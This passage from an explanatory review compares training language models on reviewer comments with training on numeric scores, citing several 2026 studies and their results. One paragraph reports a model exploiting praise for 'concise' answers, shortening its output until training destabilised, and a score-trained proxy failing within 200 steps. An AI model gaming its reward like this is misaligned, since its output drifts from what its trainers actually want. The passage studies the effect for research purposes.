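| Imitating correct answers, then GRPO on scores | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Comments, first stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Comments, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The model clearly used the comments. On one mathematics test, it scored 68.5% when its prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism. It also learned from feedback in the style of an ordinary user, such as "I'm satisfied with the final result", but its average mathematics score was 2.5 points lower than with feedback in the style of a professional reviewer.

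For the first stage, the researchers kept only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and took one correct and one incorrect answer to each. They also used the reviewer's scores to pick which comments counted as praise. The claim that the method needs no scores, checking or filtering is therefore too strong.

Leaving out the reward didn't prevent over-optimisation either. When the praise included words like "concise", the model wrote shorter answers, the reviewer praised them for being concise, and the answers became shorter still, until training became unstable. Luo and colleagues fixed this by removing comments about length. This fix works only after someone notices the problem, and it discards part of the reviewer's feedback.

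### Do scores throw information away?

Luo and colleagues point out that a redundant but correct answer and a compact one full of typos might both get a score of 0.8, which doesn't show what to fix in either. This is plainly true, but their results don't show that it matters much, because training on comments did no better than the best training on scores. The advantage of comments is hard to show in mathematics because the tests count only right answers, and a score is enough to record whether an answer is right.

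The story experiment is a better test, and at first sight it strongly supports them. The proxy that learned only from scores failed within 200 steps, while the one that learned from full judgements recovered the whole gap. A version that learned from the critiques without the scores did as well as one that had both, so the scores apparently added nothing to the critiques.

But the ceiling in that experiment also came from training on scores. Scores were enough when the expert judged every story, but they fell short when a proxy had to predict them for stories the expert had never read. A critique pointing out that the ending contradicts the opening gives the proxy a flaw to look for in the next story, whereas a score of 62 doesn't. So the information that a score leaves out seems to be mainly what a reward model needs in unseen states.

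Even in this comparison, some of the difference may come from reasoning rather than from the critiques. The proxies that learned from critiques wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, while the other proxy gave a score directly. Ye and Benton didn't train a proxy that reasons but learns only from scores, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

Scores have a more basic weakness on hard tasks. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that if every sampled answer to a question is wrong, they all score 0, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A comment can still show where an answer went wrong. In *self-distillation*, the model acts as its own teacher when it has such a comment in its prompt, and training moves the word choices it makes without the comment towards those it makes with the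 comment. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) contrasts this with feedback-conditional policies, which treat a comment as a goal and don't use it to find the faulty part of a failed answer.

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared this approach with GRPO on right-or-wrong rewards. Self-distillation with a step-by-step critique scored 16.11 points higher than GRPO. Replacing the critique with a reference solution lowered the score by only 5.27 points, so about two thirds of the lead didn't depend on the critique.
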